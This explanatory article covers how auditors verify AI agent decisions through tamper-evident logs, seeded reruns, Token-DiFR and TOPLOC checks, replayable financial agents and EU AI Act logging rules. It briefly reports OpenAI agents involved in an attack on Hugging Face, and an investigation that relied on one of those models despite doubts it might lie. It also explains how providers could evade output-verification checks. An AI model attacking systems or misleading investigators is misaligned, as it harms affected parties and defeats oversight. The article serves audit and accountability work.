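An auditor examines a past decision, whereas a developer reruns an agent to improve it. The auditor has to establish what the system did, whether the model named in the records produced the output, and whether the decision was justified. A trustworthy log shows what the system did, and rerunning the model can show whether it produced the output. Neither is enough to show that the decision was justified, because that depends on the facts of the case and the rules that applied to it.

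### A refused loan, a year later

Suppose a bank uses an agent to assess loan applications. The bank allows a loan only if the applicant's monthly debt payments, including the new one, stay below 35% of income. An applicant who earns $3,000 a month asks for a loan that would cost her $600 a month. The agent retrieves her credit report, which lists a car loan of $500 a month as repaid. The agent counts the car loan anyway, calculates that her payments would be 37% of her income, and refuses the application. Without the car loan, the figure would have been 20%. A year later, she complains to a regulator.

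The log contains her application, the credit report as the agent received it, the calculation and the refusal letter. The auditor can rely on it only if nobody could have rewritten it unnoticed after the complaint. The bank can make edits detectable by computing a hash of the log on the day of the decision and depositing the hash with an outside party. An edited log would no longer match that hash. But a match doesn't prove that the log was complete and accurate when the hash was computed.

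The log may also name the wrong model. The provider may have served a cheaper version, or an employee may have refused the loan and asked a model to write the reasons afterwards. To check, the auditor gives the recorded prompt to the named model and compares its output with the one in the log. The prompt has to include the old credit report, because a new one would cover another year of payments. The bank must also have fixed the seed in advance. Otherwise, it could have tried different seeds until it got the answer it wanted and deleted the other runs, and the auditor's rerun would still match.

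A rerun that matches perfectly repeats the mistake of counting the repaid car loan, so the refusal is still wrong. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the calculation with the credit report. The auditor can then test whether the refusal depended on the loan by removing it from the recorded report and rerunning the agent with several seeds. But only the bank's rules can determine whether a repaid loan should count.

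| Audit question | What can answer it | What the bank must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | A log that nobody could change unnoticed | The application, the credit report as received, every prompt, output and tool call, any action by an employee, the letter, and a hash held elsewhere |
| Did this model produce this output? | Re-execution | The exact tokens, the weights, the sampling method and settings, and the seed. An exact match also needs the same hardware and software |
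| Was the decision justified? | Someone who applies the rules to the facts | The lending rules in force that day, the documents behind the figures, and the reasons given to the applicant |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) likewise recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools for investigators. The weights may be the hardest to keep, because if the bank used a closed hosted model, only the provider has them, and the provider may have retired that version within the year.

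### Recomputing with a tolerance

If the auditor's GPU or software differs from the provider's, the rerun may not exactly match the original output, even if the provider ran the model as claimed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces Token-DiFR, a method for distinguishing these harmless differences from those caused by a changed model or setting. The auditor needs the weights, the seed and the provider's sampling method, but not the same hardware.

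Many servers sample by adding a random number to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. If ℓ is a token's logit, T the temperature and g its random number, the total is

z = ℓ + T × g.

Since the seed fixes the random numbers, any disagreement between auditor and provider must come from the logits or the settings. The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's complete answer into a trusted copy of the model in a single prefill pass. At each position, the auditor then calculates

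gap = (highest total) − (total of the provider's token).

The gap is zero if the auditor and the provider chose the same token. Suppose that at one position in the refusal letter, "declined" has a total of 5.30, "refused" 5.29 and "approved" 2.10. If the provider's letter contains "refused", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain, but "approved" would give a gap of 3.20, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. The auditor computes every position from the provider's text, so the rest of the letter can still be compared after one token changes.

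When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. But a slightly altered model often matches on more than 95%, so a short text may provide little evidence. The auditor therefore limits the influence of very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs. The honest runs can come from several types of GPU, so that the tolerance reflects measured differences between them.

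Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts per configuration, generating up to 512 tokens for each prompt. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest to check. The figures measure how well the average gap separates altered outputs from honest ones, using only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

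| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | KV cache cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's summary gives a value above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but without limiting false alarms to 1%. With that limit, the value at 300 tokens is 0.977, and near-perfect detection takes about 1,000 tokens. A refusal letter is usually shorter than 1,000 tokens, so an auditor could check the provider's service over many letters but might not be able to tell whether a 4-bit model wrote a particular one. A letter from an unrelated model might be detectable from fewer tokens, but the tests didn't include that case.

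The method missed the small temperature change even with 10,000 tokens, because honest runs on different GPUs varied enough to mask it. When the auditor used the same GPU type and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. The error rates also depend on which runs count as honest, which an auditor has to decide. For this model, Hugging Face's software differed from vLLM about as much as an 8-bit cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest group in their main results.

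A simpler check, which doesn't require the seed, measures the average probability the named model assigns to the provider's tokens. But a provider could run a 4-bit model and adjust its temperature until that average was close to the expected value. This adjustment reduced the simpler check to near chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model. With a fixed seed, the provider has to return the right token at almost every position.

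In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on five commercial services offering Llama 3.1 8B. They used temperature zero, which needs no seed, and checked about 500,000 tokens from each service. Groq's outputs were close to those of the 16-bit reference model. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit model, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score is therefore evidence of a different setup, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model is worse or the provider dishonest.

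A dishonest provider could also pass such spot checks by running the full model only for requests at temperature zero. An auditor can check ordinary sampled requests only if the provider lets customers set the seed. Outsiders can't check a closed model this way because they don't have its weights.

### Comparing numbers inside the model

Another method compares some of the model's internal numbers. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's final internal state once every 32 tokens and compresses each set into a 258-byte fingerprint. The largest values are the most useful here because rounding affects them least.

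The auditor runs the text through the model and compares the new values with the fingerprint. A fingerprint fails if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent (scale) or if the remaining digits differ too much. Across different GPUs and attention kernels, honest runs had at most 28 exponent mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67, and substituting another model caused at least 125. The method also detected 16-bit arithmetic when the provider should have used 32-bit arithmetic.

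Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives, but they chose the thresholds after studying the errors in the same experiments, so the method could do worse on new data. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs, and warn that slight fine-tuning or minor prompt changes would be harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues say that using one fixed threshold for all models fails to detect quantization. The fingerprints do seem to contain the necessary information, because a separate classifier that Karvonen and colleagues trained on them detected 4-bit weights from relatively few tokens.

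A more basic limitation is that a fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, which someone else may have written. A bank employee could write the refusal letter, run it through the named model and obtain valid fingerprints. Token-DiFR would be more likely to detect this, since the employee's words would rarely match those the model would generate with the same seed. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a similar gap arises when a cheaper model generates the text and the full model only processes it afterwards.

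Fingerprints can still be enough when the main concern is a provider that cuts computation to save money. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used them while training a reasoning model on answers generated on other people's computers. Checking a batch was up to 100 times faster than generating it. The checkers could also test only a random sample, because the computers' operators didn't know which batches the checkers would choose and faced a penalty for invalid ones.

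An auditor who can reproduce the provider's entire configuration on a deterministic server doesn't need to allow for small differences between outputs. One rerun of the refusal letter is enough, and a single different token shows that something has changed. The cause might be a substituted model or a library update. This test requires the provider to disclose its configuration and the auditor to use the same type of GPU.

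### Replayable financial agents

A bank examiner may want to replay an agent's decisions as well as its text. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) proposes measures of how repeatable such an agent is and how closely its explanations follow the evidence.

Three measures of determinism compare later runs with the first. Action determinism is the share of runs that call the same tools in the same order. Signature determinism also requires the same arguments and results, and decision determinism requires only the same final decision. The main results use a stricter count, the share of cases in which all the runs agree.

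The measure of faithfulness is called evidence grounding:

evidence grounding = claims that match the retrieved evidence / all claims in the explanation.

A claim matches a piece of evidence if the two share enough words and the key names, and their numbers agree. On 100 examples, this rule agreed with a human annotator 89% of the time. A high score doesn't mean the agent used the evidence correctly. The refusal letter could cite a car loan of $500 a month and get a perfect score because the credit report lists one.

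An early version of the study reported a correlation of 0.45 between determinism and faithfulness, but it was calculated from reconstructed data. Khatchadourian calls that correlation an artifact in the March 2026 version. The new experiments compare determinism with accuracy instead, because having people annotate the explanations would have cost too much. The study therefore doesn't establish whether agents that repeat their decisions are also more faithful to the evidence.

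The new experiments consist of 4,705 runs at temperature zero, with seven models and three tasks of 50 cases each. In one task, the agent decides whether to escalate, investigate or dismiss an alert about a suspicious transaction. The table shows the results for the six models that used tools.

| Model | Cases with the same decision in all runs | Cases with the same tool calls in all runs | Accuracy |
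|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86% | 92% | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 44% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 44% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 40.9% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 66% | 52.0% |

Qwen2.5 was perfectly repeatable largely because it chose "investigate" for 76% of the alerts, although that was the right answer for only 20%. Half the alerts should have been dismissed, so a program that dismissed every alert would have been just as repeatable and 50% accurate, which is more accurate than four of the six models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate but often used different tool calls to reach the same decision. An auditor who required identical steps would reject many decisions that the agent reached consistently.

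Across all 21 combinations of model and task, the correlation between decision determinism and accuracy was −0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.49 to 0.31). With so few combinations, a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. Two of the combinations also come from models tested on only two cases each.

Khatchadourian recommends starting with small, repeatable models for work that regulators may want to replay, then trying to make them more accurate. He argues that accuracy figures can't be trusted for compliance until a model is highly deterministic, though he doesn't advocate deploying a model that is right 30% of the time. His claim about accuracy figures is too strong, because you can measure average accuracy without determinism, and an auditor can read what the agent decided in a particular case in a good log.

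### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 12 requires such systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to trace how they worked. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The loan applicant complained after a year, so under that minimum alone, her logs could already have been deleted. But banks must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

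Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance on both, but it doesn't require identical outputs. A system that samples its answers could comply if its error rate stayed acceptable and stable. Repeating the car-loan mistake every time might breach the requirement, even though the system's answers would be reproducible.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as credit assessment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

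Khatchadourian expects an examiner who picks past decisions at random to want every one of them reproduced. He cites the AI Act, US banking guidance from 2011 and a voluntary risk framework from the US standards institute NIST. These call for documentation, testing and monitoring, but none requires a rerun to return identical output. A bank may still want to be able to reproduce outputs exactly, because this makes it easier to settle disputes about which model it used.

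### Logs and reruns after an incident

A complete log of what AI agents did is of limited use if nobody can read it reliably. Investigations into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, relied on records of what OpenAI's agents had done. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an effort to "reconstruct the agents' activity", with the security firm CrowdStrike checking key findings. Three outside researchers produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because reading the data by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. They weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. METR's chief scientist called the model's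 analysis "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning, as The Indian Express reported in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Among other things, it wants them to determine whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. A log covers only what happened, so investigators would have to rerun the agent under changed conditions.

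### Reproducibility as a condition of openness

Outsiders who have a model's weights can check its outputs, but they can't check how its developer produced the weights. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) argues that advanced AI needs a stronger form of openness, based on copyleft, the principle behind software licenses such as the GNU General Public License. These licenses let anyone change and share a program, provided they pass on the source code on the same terms.

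Copyleft depends on a known relationship between the source code and the program that people run. Software projects such as Debian strengthen that relationship with reproducible builds, in which the same source and tools always produce exactly the same program. If someone tampers with the build server, anyone can detect the tampering by rebuilding the program and comparing the bits. The equivalent for an AI model would be retraining it from the published code, data and settings and getting identical weights. Hatta argues that users need this kind of check because nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading its weights.

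Existing definitions of openness don't go that far. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition requires the code, the weights and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The highest class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework also requires the raw training data, intermediate versions and log files. Hatta points out that even releasing all 17 of the framework's components doesn't guarantee that a rebuild would produce the same weights.

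He considers exact rebuilding difficult but not impossible, and cites earlier work that exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial model. Large language models are harder to check this way. Checking an answer takes one pass through the model, but checking the weights would take a complete training run, which few outsiders could afford. Developers also often can't legally redistribute the training data. Strictly requiring exact rebuilding would therefore exclude many models whose weights are already public.

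Hatta also hopes that rebuilding would help users detect malicious training data. A rebuild would reveal whether a developer had trained the model on data other than what it published. But if the published data were poisoned, an exact rebuild would produce the same poisoned model, so someone would still have to inspect the data.

A less demanding condition would cover only the model's use. Developers would publish the weights, and services would publish their sampling code and let customers choose the seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that services offering open models adopt a common sampling method, so that auditors don't need a different program for each service.
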